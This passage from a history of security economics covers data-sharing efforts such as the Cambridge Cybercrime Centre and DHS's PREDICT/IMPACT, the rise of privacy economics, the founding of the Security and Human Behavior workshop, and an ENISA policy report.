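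## Collecting data once and sharing it with many researchers

The confidentiality agreements that Clayton complained about in 2019 had long been the usual way to get security data. They stopped anyone from repeating a study and made studies hard to compare. If two researchers got different answers from two companies' records, readers could not tell whether the methods or the customers explained the difference. In a security conference session called *Don't Show Me Yours, I Won't Show You Mine*, Dumitras and Mazurek (2015) tried to start a discussion of how the field could use such data responsibly.

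*Valuing Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (Moore, Kenneally and colleagues, 2019) describes a wasteful system in which each team makes its own arrangement with a company for one project, other teams repeat the work, and nobody can follow a trend for long. This system was hardest on newcomers. An economist who wanted to know whether a police raid reduced online crime needed years of consistent data and rarely knew anyone who had them.

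### How little security researchers share

Tyler Moore, who co-wrote the studies of what cybercrime costs, also led a project at the University of Tulsa that measured how often security researchers share data. For *Cybersecurity Research Datasets* (2018), Zheng, Robbins and colleagues inspected 965 of the 2,037 papers that ten conferences and workshops, including WEIS, published from 2012 to 2016. They labelled 391 papers by hand, trained a program on these to find other papers that used or created data, and checked by hand everything that went into the analysis. About three-quarters of the existing datasets that researchers used were public, but only about a fifth of the datasets they created became public, and this share stayed flat over the five years.

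The project has published several versions of the last figure. The 2018 paper's abstract gives 20% and its slides give 18%. The 2019 valuation paper gives 15%, but Moore and colleagues' slides for it give 18%. The likeliest explanation is that the team sometimes counted papers and sometimes counted datasets. Dark Reading's *Better Cybersecurity Research Requires More Data Sharing* reports that 55% of the 965 papers used data, 56% of those created their own, and 6% of the whole sample both created data and released it. That is about 58 papers out of 297, or nearly 20%. One paper can create several datasets, so the percentage would be lower for datasets than for papers if authors who created more datasets were less likely to release them. But the difference between 18% and 20% could also come from rounding in the 6% figure, and the 15% may be a mistake.

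All of these figures may understate sharing somewhat. Zheng and colleagues counted a dataset as public only if the paper explicitly said so, which leaves out authors who would send their data to anyone who asked. FICS Research's *Unlocking the Potential of Data Reuse for Computer Security Researchers* (2025) examined 948 papers that had each created a dataset. Almost 60% of the computer security papers didn't state whether their data were available, which suggests that many authors still don't consider the question. Most of the papers that did state this offered full or partial access, but the documentation was inconsistent and sometimes hard to understand even with the paper at hand.

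Researchers who keep their data private may be giving up citations. In the Tulsa sample, papers that released a new dataset had a median of 14.2 citations a year, compared with 9.3 for papers whose authors kept their new data private and 10 for papers that used only existing data or none. Peterson (2018) reported these differences as gains of 53% and 42% in *CSET '18*, an account of the workshop where Moore presented the study. The gain remained after the team adjusted for a paper's age, where it appeared and the type of data. But stronger teams may both write better papers and feel safer releasing their data, which could explain the difference. A citation also doesn't show that anyone reused the dataset.

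### Legal and ethical barriers

Companies that refuse to share data usually cite the law first. Privacy and data protection rules, customer contracts and trade secrets can make a company liable for data it hands over. The laws involved contain few exceptions for research, although Moore and colleagues point out that they were not written to stop it. A company's lawyer therefore sees a risk and no protection. American law gives some protection to companies that warn one another about attacks, but this has not led them to share much with researchers. Some companies also use legal uncertainty as an excuse when they have other reasons to refuse, such as fear that the data will reveal their poor security.

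Protecting the people in a dataset can also make it useless for some research. Network records contain the addresses of the computers that sent and received each message. If the provider scrambles the addresses, researchers may be unable to reconstruct an attack to test a new detection system. If the provider leaves the addresses intact but forbids contacting those machines, researchers cannot check which parts of the Internet have gone down. No contract removes this trade-off, so a provider must know what researchers want to do before choosing sensible restrictions.

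Ethics committees have trouble with security research because it is often unclear whether a study of machines involves people. American researchers with federal funding must protect their human subjects. Many security researchers argue that these rules do not apply to them, but an infected computer belongs to someone, and an experiment on malicious software may affect a medical device. Data stolen by hackers and later leaked is also a problem because the people it describes never agreed to be studied.

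A company that shares its data bears the legal risk and the cost of preparing the data now, while the benefits come later and go mostly to other people. Even without the legal risk, it would have little to gain. This is an example of the externalities that security economists study, and it limits the data they need for their own research. Charging for the data, the usual remedy, would exclude many academics, even though serving one more user costs almost nothing once the data exist. Moore and his colleagues concluded that research data will remain scarce unless someone, probably a government, pays for them on everyone's behalf.

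Researchers had found limited ways to use company data. Doctoral students worked at companies for a few months, which meant they didn't need permission to take data outside, but they had to leave it behind when they left. The antivirus company Symantec let approved outsiders run experiments on some of its records. Such programmes have struggled to meet demand, and many did not last long. Two larger efforts, one British and one American, instead collected data to share with outside researchers.

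### The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre

The University of Cambridge opened its Cybercrime Centre on 1 October 2015 with a grant from a British research council. Anderson led the bid's research team, and Clayton became the first director. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) is the fullest account of the Centre's work. Alice Hutchings is the current director, so she and Clayton were assessing their own work.

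They examined 203 publications, surveyed users, and interviewed twelve people in ten sessions. Four of the twelve were or had been members of the Centre, including both directors. They sent the survey to 452 people who had signed data-sharing agreements, but 74 invitations bounced, and the 44 replies are about 12% of the rest. They acknowledge that they did not ask anyone whose application had failed. Their counts of papers and agreements are therefore much better evidence than their satisfaction scores.

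The Centre collects most of its data itself. Its largest archive, CrimeBB, contains discussions from forums where people trade stolen data, hacking tools and advice. A program called CrimeBot copies new posts, and its developers must keep adjusting it as the forums change their logins and defences. CrimeBB grew from about 48 million posts from four forums in 2018 to more than 129 million from 40 forums in six languages by 2025, going back to 2002. A doctoral student working alone could hardly build such an archive, and would probably end up with data from a few forums over a short period.

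The Centre also runs a network of decoy computers, which had 80 machines at its peak. They pose as the badly configured machines that attackers use to flood websites. The decoys answer just enough requests to look genuine and then stop for 30 minutes, so they add almost nothing to an attack. CrimeBot records that a post contained a picture but does not download it, since the picture could be illegal or harm whoever opens it. This is prudent, but Clayton regrets losing the pictures, because on many sites they are the main content of a post.

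#### Releasing data before analysing them

Academics who spend years collecting data usually keep it to themselves until they have published their own papers. Clayton thought this was a poor rule for studying crime, because "two-year-old data is not as much use". The Centre therefore releases data at once, often when its own staff "haven't necessarily looked at it first", so outsiders can be the first to publish a discovery from data the Centre paid to collect.

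Sharing data early doesn't seem to have hurt the Centre's researchers. Of the 203 publications, 131 used the Centre's data. Current or former members of the Centre wrote or co-wrote 80 of these, and outsiders wrote the other 51. People who know how a dataset was collected have an advantage over outsiders even when the data is released early. Young researchers with fewer papers may still have more to lose from sharing early than an established centre does.

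By 2025 the Centre's agreements covered 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Academic researchers apply with a short description of their project, the Centre checks that it is relevant, and a legal agreement sets out what they may do with the data. The reviewers first tried to look up each licence holder's publications, but many researchers had changed universities or shared a name with someone else. Searching for the Centre's name worked better because users must credit it in their papers, though this missed student theses and authors who forgot the credit.

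The review describes use of the data as growing at an accelerating rate, but its own numbers suggest slower growth. The busiest year was 2024, with 18 papers. The other eight years from 2017 to 2025 must have averaged about 14, even though use dipped in 2021 and 2022 and the 2025 count was incomplete.

#### Requests that didn't become papers

People request far more data than they publish on, as the Centre's most popular archives show.

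| Archive | Contents | Requests | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrimeBB | Posts from 40 crime and hacking forums | 314 | 65 |
| ExtremeBB | Posts from 17 extremist forums | 86 | 12 |
| CrimeCC | Messages from 1,521 crime-related chat channels | 84 | 5 |
| Emails | Phishing and advance-fee fraud messages | 76 | 2 |

Some of the gap is harmless. CrimeCC is recent, and papers take years. Among the survey's respondents, 36% had used the Centre's data for a thesis or student project, which the search would mostly have missed. Others requested several datasets but used only one, because they could not tell from the website what each contained. A master's student recalled that her supervisor had little idea what was in the data before she started. The gap is harder to excuse for the email archive, whose contents go back to the early 2000s.

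Delays also put off some users. Although 83% of respondents were satisfied with the application form, 23% were dissatisfied with the wait for a response, the worst result for any part of the process. One doctoral student sent a reminder, thinking the Centre had forgotten the application. The reviewers explain that lawyers at the applicant's university sometimes cause the delay. They don't know how many people gave up, because they surveyed only those who succeeded.

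#### PostCog

Researchers often found it easier to get the data than to open them. The Centre supplied copies of its databases, and Clayton recalls that even technically skilled users came back after a week to ask "how do you load this?" Pete and Chua had already found this problem in 2019, in *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*. They wrote to 65 users and received 16 replies, nine of them complete. One user found by trial and error that the database would load only in a particular version of the software. Most respondents could already program, so the survey probably missed the people who had the most trouble.

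By 2025 the Centre had users in psychology, sociology and governance, although economics appeared only among the "other" answers to the survey. Setting up the data was difficult for 32% of respondents. A psychology professor said that his team had found the database files "very confusing and difficult". A master's student could not use the database software on her university's server, so she converted everything to spreadsheets and lost some of the information.

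The Centre's remedy was PostCog, a website where users can search the posts without writing any code. They can filter by forum, date or labels that a program has given each post, such as whether it is a question or a tutorial and which crime it concerns. They can download the results as a spreadsheet. Half of the survey's respondents had used it. Programmers used it slightly more than social scientists, because it let them look over an archive before spending days installing it. But none of the four outside postgraduate students the reviewers interviewed had heard of PostCog when they started. Most users learn about the Centre from colleagues, and a supervisor who joined before PostCog existed may pass on out-of-date advice.

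#### Checking what the police achieved

The cost studies had recommended that governments spend more on catching online criminals. With the Centre's archives, researchers could study what police action achieved. Several studies were about booters, services that flood a website with traffic for a fee. Ben Collier and colleagues found that arrests and prison sentences reduced the number of attacks only briefly. When the FBI seized 15 booters' website addresses in 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. A larger international operation that began in late 2022 reduced attacks by 20% to 40% at first, but the market recovered within about six weeks.

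Researchers could also disagree about the effects of the same kind of intervention. Britain's National Crime Agency bought online advertisements telling likely customers that booters are illegal, and Collier's team concluded that this had stopped the growth of attacks from Britain. Asier Moneva and Rutger Leukfeldt then studied seven similar campaigns in six European countries and found mixed results. They suspected that police visits to young suspects' homes explained part of the British success. Such arguments about cause and effect are ordinary in economics, but security researchers could rarely have them while each team had its own private data.

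Researchers who share a dataset also share its faults. Marcin Nawrocki found in his doctoral research that large networks of decoys observe fewer than 5% of the flooding attacks seen by companies that sell protection against them. If the attacks that decoys miss change differently after a police raid, ten papers based on decoy data will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

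#### Funding

The Centre gives its data away and is funded by research grants, now mainly from the European Research Council, and by donations from Meta and Google. Hutchings told the interviewer that "the biggest challenge at the moment is funding". Research councils prefer new projects with an end date, while the Centre has to pay every year for storage and for repairs to programs that break whenever a forum changes its pages. PostCog's users have asked for better tools for mapping networks of people and support for more languages, which would also need maintenance.

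Criminals have also been moving from forums to chat services such as Telegram and Discord. The Centre noticed that forum activity was falling and began collecting messages from chat channels, where it is harder to tell which ones belong to the same conversation. Without this change, CrimeBB would have covered less and less of online crime, even as it grew.

### PREDICT and IMPACT

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched PREDICT, later renamed IMPACT, in 2006. DHS paid other researchers to collect data, whereas the Cambridge Centre collects most of its data itself. By the end of September 2018, 14 providers had offered 209 datasets, and the programme had received 2,276 requests. Each provider kept and distributed its own data, while a central office checked applicants and supplied standard contracts. Providers could specialise, and none had to hand over its records to the government.

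The contracts set out what a user could do with the data and for how long, limited each side's liability, required encryption for sensitive data, and required users to destroy the data when their research ended. There were three levels of access: unrestricted, "quasi-restricted" and restricted. Anyone accepted for unrestricted data only had to click to agree, while restricted data required a signed agreement and the provider's approval. For the most sensitive data, a provider could let researchers run an analysis without seeing the records. Users seldom objected to these terms, which is encouraging, but this isn't evidence of how many companies decided not to offer data.

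Applicants had to be researchers from approved countries and had to explain what was new about their project. Providers decided whether to allow commercial use. The programme's published statistics sort requests by purpose rather than by the user's profession. About 31% of requests were to analyse the data for its own sake, 28% to test a technology, 28% to develop one, 6% to defend the applicant's own organisation and 3% to teach. One request could count towards several purposes. The written reasons show how varied the users were. One wanted to protect Marine Corps networks, another was designing exercises for a statistics course in Virginia, and another was mentoring cadets at the Air Force Academy.

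#### What made a dataset popular

Moore and colleagues used regressions on 196 datasets to estimate how each feature affected the number of requests from 2016 onwards, holding the other features constant. Each figure below is the estimated change in a dataset's number of requests. An asterisk marks weak evidence, and "unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Feature | All requests | Approved requests |
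|---|---|---|
| Each extra year on offer | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| Each year since collection began | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Collection still under way | +6.6 | +5.1 |
| Attack data, compared with security alerts | +6.7 | +6.2 |
| Maps of the Internet's structure, compared with security alerts | −5.6* | −4.5* |
| Commercial use allowed | −6.8 | −4.9 |
| Quasi-restricted, compared with unrestricted | +3.5* | Unclear |
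| Restricted, compared with unrestricted | Unclear | −5.3 |

A dataset that was still being collected was about as popular as a similar finished one that was nearly eight years newer, so a provider with an old dataset could do more for its popularity by updating it than by replacing it. The figures for restrictions are harder to interpret. Allowing commercial use is unlikely to have reduced requests, so providers were probably more willing to allow it for their less interesting data. Sensitive data may likewise be both more useful and more restricted. The clearest drawback of restrictions appeared at the approval stage, where restricted datasets had about five fewer approved requests than similar unrestricted ones. Together, the features explained only a quarter of the variation in requests, so a funder could not use them to predict confidently which new dataset researchers would want.

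### Testing the $663 million estimate

IMPACT's data were free, so they had no market price. Moore and his colleagues instead estimated what the programme had saved researchers who would otherwise have had to collect the data. Eight providers had reported their yearly costs for staff and equipment. Adding up the median for each type of cost came to $291,575, which the team multiplied by the number of requests:

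2,276 × $291,575 ≈ $663 million

Co-author Erin Kenneally worked at DHS, which funded the research, so both had an interest in a large number. But the paper includes an open account of its method and most of what a reader needs to test it.

DHS asked people with approved requests what they did with the data, and 114 replied. Only 60% had used the dataset. Of those who had, 72% said they would not have collected it themselves, so IMPACT saved collection costs for only the other 28%.

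| Assumption | Estimated saving |
|---|---|
| Every request saved the full cost | $663 million |
| Only requests whose data were used saved it | About $400 million |
| Only users who would have collected the data saved it | About $112 million |

The team showed the 60% adjustment as a second line on a graph but kept $663 million as its headline figure. Even the lowest figure relies on answers from 114 people, and people who had used the data were probably more likely to answer. The count of 2,276 also appears to include requests that the programme never approved.

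The 72% gained something too, since IMPACT may have made their research possible, but the cost of collection is a poor measure of how much. Someone who would not have spent $291,575 on a dataset either didn't think it was worth that much or didn't have the money. Their research may have been worth far less than the data cost or, in a few cases, far more.

The $291,575 estimate is doubtful. About half the providers spent around $100,000 a year and the other half around $600,000, so few spent close to that amount. It is also the cost of running a provider for a year, not of making one dataset, and the 14 providers offered about 15 datasets each. A researcher who wanted only one dataset would probably have spent much less. But some datasets took several years to collect, and the estimate leaves out the cost to an outsider of learning how to collect them.

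A more useful question is whether sharing paid for itself. A typical provider received about 50 requests a year. If the survey is right, about eight of these came from people who used the data and would otherwise have collected it themselves. Sharing therefore covered the provider's costs if each of the eight saved at least an eighth of the provider's yearly budget. It is uncertain whether they did, because each provider offered many datasets. A full calculation would also add any benefit to the other users and subtract the cost of the central office.

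The programme's managers could learn more from the cost per request, which ranged from $1,567 to $13,394 among four large providers. Spending more on a dataset did almost nothing to attract users. Moore and his colleagues suggested that funders give more weight to the number of requests they expect per dollar. This would help to weed out datasets that nobody wants, but if applied strictly, it would also penalise specialised data that only a few people can use and that they could not get elsewhere.

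DHS was paying for all of this in 2019. That year, Moore told Dark Reading that the field needed more funders because it had only "a very small amount of money from DHS". By then, IMPACT's users had published hundreds of papers, and Moore and his colleagues knew of no comparable platform.

### The two models compared

| | Cambridge Cybercrime Centre | PREDICT and IMPACT (to 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects | Mainly the Centre's staff | 14 providers that DHS paid |
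| Legal terms | An agreement that aims to prevent misuse and requires users to credit the Centre | Standard contracts with three levels of restriction |
| Who may apply | Academic researchers | Researchers from approved countries, with commercial use if the provider allows it |
| Tools | PostCog, and programs that label posts | Analysis without access to the records, for some sensitive data |
| Funding | Research grants and company donations | One government department |
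| Upkeep | The Centre repairs its own programs and adds new sources | Each provider maintains its own data |
| Use | 473 scholars and 131 papers in ten years | 2,276 requests in about twelve years, and hundreds of papers |

The Centre's model makes it easier to keep data consistent over many years and to adapt when criminals move. But it depends on a small group of people who must keep winning grants. IMPACT could offer more kinds of data, and losing one provider would not have closed it, but all its money came from one department. Providers also offered what they had or knew how to collect, which was not always what users wanted.

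### Signs that a repository is failing

A repository can seem useful for years after it has stopped being so, because the number of records and registered users seldom falls. The age of its newest records is a better guide. *Cybersecurity datasets* (2026) lists what researchers need, including recent data, accurate labels showing which events were attacks, and a way to match one dataset with another. A large archive of unlabelled records that stopped growing five years ago meets few of these needs.

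Another sign is that a dataset is still popular with applicants after several years but has led to almost no papers. One paper for every five requests may be normal, given how many users are students, but almost none probably means that people are finding the data isn't what they expected. The managers can check by asking users a year later what they did with the data, as DHS did. They can also publish a short sample so that people know what they are requesting.

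Long waits for a licence are an early warning that researchers may give up, especially if applicants have to send reminders. Managers should also count abandoned applications, which neither the Centre's survey nor DHS's includes. Otherwise, a repository can report that nearly all its users are satisfied even if only the most patient applicants get data.

Outsiders wrote 39% of the papers that used the Centre's data. If that share fell steadily, the Centre would be turning into an ordinary research group with an unusually good private archive. Losing contact with users would be another warning sign, because the managers could no longer tell them about corrections or new tools. About one in six of the Centre's survey invitations bounced, which the reviewers attribute mostly to young researchers changing universities.

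The most serious sign is a budget that funds new datasets but not repairs to old ones. Collection can then stop without anyone deciding to end it, for instance when a forum changes its login page and the programmer who would have fixed the crawler has left at the end of a grant. If the forum closes before the crawler is fixed, researchers can't collect what they missed.

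## Letting behavioural security and privacy economics form their own communities

The Cambridge archives suited researchers who wanted to count crimes. Others at WEIS wanted to know why users make poor choices about security and privacy, which required psychologists and experiments. Their work goes back to a short paper at the first WEIS. Six years later, the paper's author helped start a second workshop, SHB. Meanwhile, the economics of privacy was also growing outside both workshops.

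### Acquisti's reply to Varian

Economists had written about privacy long before WEIS. In the late 1970s the Chicago legal scholar Richard Posner treated privacy as the concealment of information, usually unflattering, and thought that protecting it made markets less efficient. Economists then wrote little about it until the mid-1990s, when personal records were moving onto computers (Acquisti, 2023, *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*).

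Varian's 1996 essay, later reprinted as *Economic Aspects of Personal Privacy* (Varian, 2009), gave privacy economics a friendlier start. Platypus Economics' *a primer on the economics of privacy* illustrates the essay's first step with an airline passenger who eats fish but not meat. She wants the airline to know this, so privacy can't just mean secrecy. A shopper is glad for a shop to know her tastes, but not the most she would pay, because the shop could then charge her that. Also in 1996, Kenneth Laudon proposed a national market in personal data. Celebrities could already claim payment when a business used their image, and he wanted to give everyone a similar right over their data.

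Acquisti's 2002 paper, *Privacy and Security of Personal Information*, was partly a reply to a model he had written with Varian, in which society gains when shops use cookies to recognise returning customers. He still accepted this for what he called a person's on-line identity, the record of her tastes and purchases. He worried about her off-line identity, such as her name or card number, which shops routinely link to that record. If thieves steal the number from a merchant's database, she seldom learns which merchant lost it. The merchant therefore rarely pays and has little reason to be careful, much like the British banks. Few customers would pay for protection, so the companies that sold it struggled.

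Acquisti also suggested that people discount the future "hyperbolically", meaning they mark down anything that isn't immediate but hardly distinguish between two later dates. Suppose that installing a privacy tool takes effort a person values at $6 and saves her an expected $10 of harm a year later, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. Today she compares $6 of effort with $5 of savings, so she doesn't install it. If a survey asks whether she will install it next month, both amounts lie in the future, so she compares $3 with $5 and honestly answers yes. But when next month comes, the effort is immediate and she puts it off again.

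Acquisti called this short-sightedness a hypothesis and suggested in a footnote how to test it, but Anderson treats it in his memoir as something Acquisti had shown.

### Why people who worry about privacy don't protect it

A year later, *Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2003) collected evidence that people's behaviour often doesn't match the concern they express about privacy. In an American government study, 67% of consumers were "very concerned" about the privacy of what they disclosed online. But in an experiment Grossklags had run with two colleagues, even people classed as privacy advocates gave away personal information for small rewards.

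They considered several ways to explain the gap away. Perhaps the worriers and the careless are different people, but the experiment had recorded both the attitudes and the behaviour of each participant. Selling one's data might also be a different decision from paying to protect it. But people had told surveys that they would pay for protection, and then they hadn't. Others protect themselves by abandoning a purchase, which still leaves open why they ignore cheap tools that would let them complete it. Acquisti and Grossklags wrote the decision as

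*u* = *δ*[*v*(a), *p*(a)] + *γ*[*v*(t), *p*(t)] − *c*

Here *u* is what a person gains from a transaction. The first bracket combines the payoff from keeping her information private, *v*(a), with the chance that her chosen technology will keep it private, *p*(a). The second bracket combines the payoff from completing the transaction, *v*(t), with the chance that the technology will let her complete it, *p*(t). The functions *δ* and *γ* are unspecified, and *c* is the cost of the technology. An anonymous email service, for example, raises *p*(a) but lowers *p*(t), because it is less reliable than ordinary email.

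Nobody does this calculation in practice, and people can misjudge any of its terms. They may not know of a risk or of a tool against it. They may fear that using encryption makes them look as if they have something to hide, a concern few people think of when answering a questionnaire. The paper described an experiment to separate these causes but reported no results.

Other researchers doubted that people were short-sighted. Camp cites Adam Shostack and Paul Syverson, who pointed out that curtains and locking mailboxes sell well and concluded that privacy sells when the offer is clear. She also describes experiments in which people whose weight, salary or age was far from the average demanded more money to reveal it, which looks like sensible pricing. If buyers are confused rather than short-sighted, they may only need a label they can understand instead of a law to protect them. The shopping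 experiment that Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti presented at WEIS in 2007 supported the use of labels, since some shoppers paid more once they could easily compare sites.

Later work suggested that the value people put on privacy is unstable. Acquisti offered people a choice between a $10 card that kept them anonymous and a $12 card that identified them, and their choice depended partly on which card they had been given first. *What is privacy worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2010) also found that this value changed markedly with the order of the options. Experiments like these can't give a regulator a single figure for what privacy is worth to consumers.

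### The decision to start SHB

A few months after the first WEIS, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics. He and the late Amos Tversky had studied the mental shortcuts that lead people into systematic errors. Anderson recalls that the prize got people's attention and began to move behavioural economics towards the centre of the discipline. Behavioural work at WEIS had begun before the prize, with talks at the first workshop by Acquisti and by Paul Thompson, who spoke on attacks that manipulate what people believe. More behavioural papers followed each year, mostly from Berkeley students.

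Usability researchers already had their own meeting by then. Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon started the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS) in 2005 for work on problems such as passwords that people can't remember. SOUPS now has its own workshops. One of them, HATS, planned for August 2026, called for short papers on how people and AI systems can share security work.

When WEIS came to Carnegie Mellon in 2007, Acquisti held a joint post there in the business school and in George Loewenstein's department of decision sciences, and Loewenstein gave the keynote. At that meeting, Acquisti, Schneier and Anderson decided to start a third event alongside WEIS and SOUPS. By Anderson's account, each WEIS had several behavioural papers and SOUPS had some, but both had plenty of papers on their core topics. He and his colleagues also wanted to study deception and the public's overreaction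 to terrorism, which fitted neither meeting. David Clark offered a room at MIT for the new event.

### The first SHB and the nineteenth

SHB met on 30 June and 1 July 2008, just after that year's WEIS. The announcement, SHB (2008), argued that security is both a feeling and a reality, and that the two often differ. People felt safer than they were when they saw a key symbol in the corner of a web browser, and far less safe than they were on aeroplanes. The announcement listed 45 confirmed attendees, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, known for his work on lying, the magician James Randi and a photographer. Blaze (2008), in *Security and Human Behavior Workshop*, counted 42 researchers at the event.

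The organisers tried to stop people from sitting with others from their own discipline. Stajano (2008), in *Security and Human Behaviour 2008*, noticed that they had put out too few chairs for the audience, so there were only enough seats if people also used those on the speakers' panel. Speakers leaving the panel had to swap places with the next ones, which mixed the disciplines every 90 minutes. Stajano thought this got people talking to almost everyone else.

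Michael Roe of Microsoft was more critical in *Trip Report* (Roe, 2008). He said that several speakers had called the public's fear of terrorism irrationally high and its fear of Internet fraud irrationally low. Some gave figures for terrorism, but none gave any for fraud, so the public might have been right to ignore fraud. Several people wanted the next workshop to focus on one concrete problem, such as phishing.

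The audience caught errors that a single discipline might have missed. Anderson and Tyler Moore had found that people's ability to spot phishing correlated with their scores on two psychological tests, of empathy and of interest in systems. Listeners objected that high scorers might have read more computer magazines. They suggested controlling for gender and computing education, and putting both scores into one regression instead of two. Loewenstein reported that people admitted to more embarrassing behaviour on a website that looked like a joke than on one that looked like a university's. He also reported that promising to protect people's privacy made them less forthcoming, which reminded Roe of Randi's advice never to tell an audience that a deck of cards is ordinary.

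SHB has kept its format. Everyone attends by invitation and gives a talk, and nobody submits a paper, whereas WEIS chooses its speakers by refereeing unpublished papers from an open call. Talks last six to eight minutes, according to *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2024* (Schneier, 2024). With five speakers in a 90-minute session, as was usual in 2008, that would leave at least 50 minutes for discussion. Anderson put the limit at about 60 people, but recent meetings have been smaller. According to *Security and Human Behavior (SHB) 2022* (Schneier, 2022), about 40 people came to the 2022 meeting, the first in person after the pandemic. About 50 came in 2024.

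SHB's 19th meeting was set for 19 and 20 May 2026 at Virginia Tech's campus near Washington. *Security and Human Behavior 2026* invited people to present their current, favourite or most representative research. The standard fee was $425, or $150 for doctoral students, and anyone with a grant was asked for $720 to help with other people's travel. The organisers were Schneier, Acquisti and Anthony Vance of Virginia Tech. SHB has continued for three meetings since Anderson's death, but it still relies on two of its founders.

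SHB has also depended on fewer hosts than WEIS. According to the list in its *Security and Human Behavior*, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard hosted 11 of its 17 meetings in person. This saves the organisers from finding a new host each year, but it brings in fewer strangers, and an invitation list already tends to favour people the organisers know. Schneier wrote in 2024 that most people at SHB are "individually interdisciplinary". That makes for good conversation, but a psychologist who has never thought about security is now less likely to attend than in 2008.

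### Privacy economics in mainstream economics

Privacy economists had less need of a new workshop, because other economists were already interested in their work. Companies were making money from personal data, governments were regulating it, and both left records that economists could analyse. Acquisti, Curtis Taylor and Liad Wagman surveyed the results in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2016. Economists who had never been to a security meeting could learn from it what the questions were and who had worked on them. Papers on privacy have appeared in the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, two of the five journals that count most towards tenure.

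In 2022 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American organisation with many leading economists as members, held a workshop on the economics of privacy in May and a tutorial in November. Avi Goldfarb organised them with Catherine Tucker, who had presented the study of hospital encryption at WEIS in 2010 with Amalia Miller. In *The Economics of Privacy*, Tucker (2023) calls the workshop a "one-off", says the tutorial was for doctoral students, and thanks the Sloan Foundation for its support. She still considered the number of researchers small for the subject's importance. Acquisti, writing five months earlier, called the field remarkably successful, which is compatible with Tucker's view because a small field can publish in excellent journals.

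Acquisti thought that success had a drawback. In his view, most economists still treat privacy as restricting the flow of data, while other scholars see it as control over what one shares and with whom. One of his examples, "Privacy at What Cost?" from the NBER workshop, studied the use of electronic records to trace HIV patients who had stopped treatment. It equated privacy with a patient's refusal to be traced, so privacy appeared to lead to deaths. Acquisti replied that patients who trusted the clinic with their data would be more willing to share it, and that the problem was too little privacy.

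He and Tucker agree that economists have measured the harms of privacy rules far more often than their benefits. Tucker suggests studying rules whose benefits should be plain, such as those that stop advertisers from targeting people with addictions.

They also interpret the gap between words and behaviour differently. Tucker notes that economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, which would suggest that most people don't care much about privacy. Acquisti thinks they care but face obstacles to protecting it. The experiment with the two cards gives him some support, because people's choices changed with the card they happened to hold first, which makes those choices a poor guide to what they want.

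Acquisti traces this narrow view back to Posner, more than twenty years before WEIS began, so it didn't start when economists left a mixed workshop, where a lawyer or an engineer might have objected. At most, the economists' own meetings did little to correct it.

### What WEIS lost and gained

The separation was only partial. The 2026 WEIS call for papers made privacy one of four main headings and listed the behavioural economics of privacy under it. Susan Athey, that year's keynote speaker, co-wrote a well-known paper on the privacy gap. Behavioural security seems to have moved further away. The call notes that earlier workshops examined human behaviour in security decisions but doesn't list it among the current topics, although it welcomes other topics.

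WEIS gained room for its main subjects and kept its leaders. Four of the seven people who chaired sessions at the first WEIS were on the list for the first SHB: Anderson, Varian, Odlyzko and Doug Tygar. Gordon and Loeb were not. Attendance at WEIS passed 100 by 2012, so SHB did not draw away most of its participants, but nobody has published figures for the years just before and after 2008 that could show a smaller loss.

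The drawback of separate meetings was probably that researchers at each heard less criticism from those at the other. At WEIS, Anderson's group later presented the estimates of fraud losses that Roe had found missing at SHB. A theorist who assumes that firms choose their security budgets rationally would also benefit from hearing a psychologist explain why managers don't. In 2008 a researcher invited to SHB could attend both meetings in one trip, but in 2026 they were two weeks apart on opposite coasts.

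### Judging when a group should leave

The behavioural researchers were ready to run their own meeting in 2007, and other organisers can check whether their groups meet the same conditions. The researchers had more questions than WEIS could fit into its programme, and some, such as how to detect a lie, needed people who had no reason to submit a paper on the economics of information security. They also had three willing organisers and the offer of a room. A group that wants more slots but has nobody willing to run a meeting should ask the parent workshop for a session instead.

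A group has probably left too early if its new meeting attracts only people who already attended the old one. Another warning sign is that its members keep guessing at facts that researchers at the parent workshop are measuring, as the speakers who called the public irrational did in 2008. One such lapse in the first year means little, but the same lapse after five years would mean that the two groups had stopped reading each other's work.

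A third sign is that speakers present old material, though SHB's format makes this hard to interpret. Blaze found that most speakers in 2008 gave overviews of their fields or described work they had already published, which is reasonable when strangers meet. After several years, a healthy group should also have joint papers. The organisers say that SHB has often led to new joint projects, but they publish no list, and the workshop has no proceedings, so the projects are hard to count. Anyone who starts a similar meeting could ask participants every year what projects they have begun with people they met there.

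The easiest precaution is to hold the new meeting directly after the established one, as SHB did with WEIS in its first year. Invited people who were already travelling to WEIS could also try SHB by extending their trip by two days.

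## Taking findings into European and British policy

While helping to plan SHB, Anderson was writing a report for the European Union with three other WEIS regulars. ENISA, the EU's security agency, had asked in August 2007 for bids to study what was holding back good security in the single market. A month later it gave the contract to Anderson, Rainer Böhme, Richard Clayton and Tyler Moore. Anderson, Böhme and colleagues (2008) recall in *Security Economics and European Policy* that they consulted many interested parties and presented draft proposals at a meeting in Brussels in December. ENISA published the finished report on 7 March 2008, and a shorter version went to that summer's WEIS.

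*Security Economics and The Internal Market*, by Anderson, Böhme and colleagues, puts fifteen recommendations in a four-page summary before about a hundred pages of argument. Most are one sentence long and name the body that should act, so an official could take one up without reading the rest.

The team also had to explain why the EU should act, rather than only national governments. One of their examples was a large Russian phishing gang. The London police might find that only 5% of its victims were British and 1% were Londoners, and decide that the case wasn't worth their time. But 30% to 40% of the victims might be European, which would justify a European investigation.

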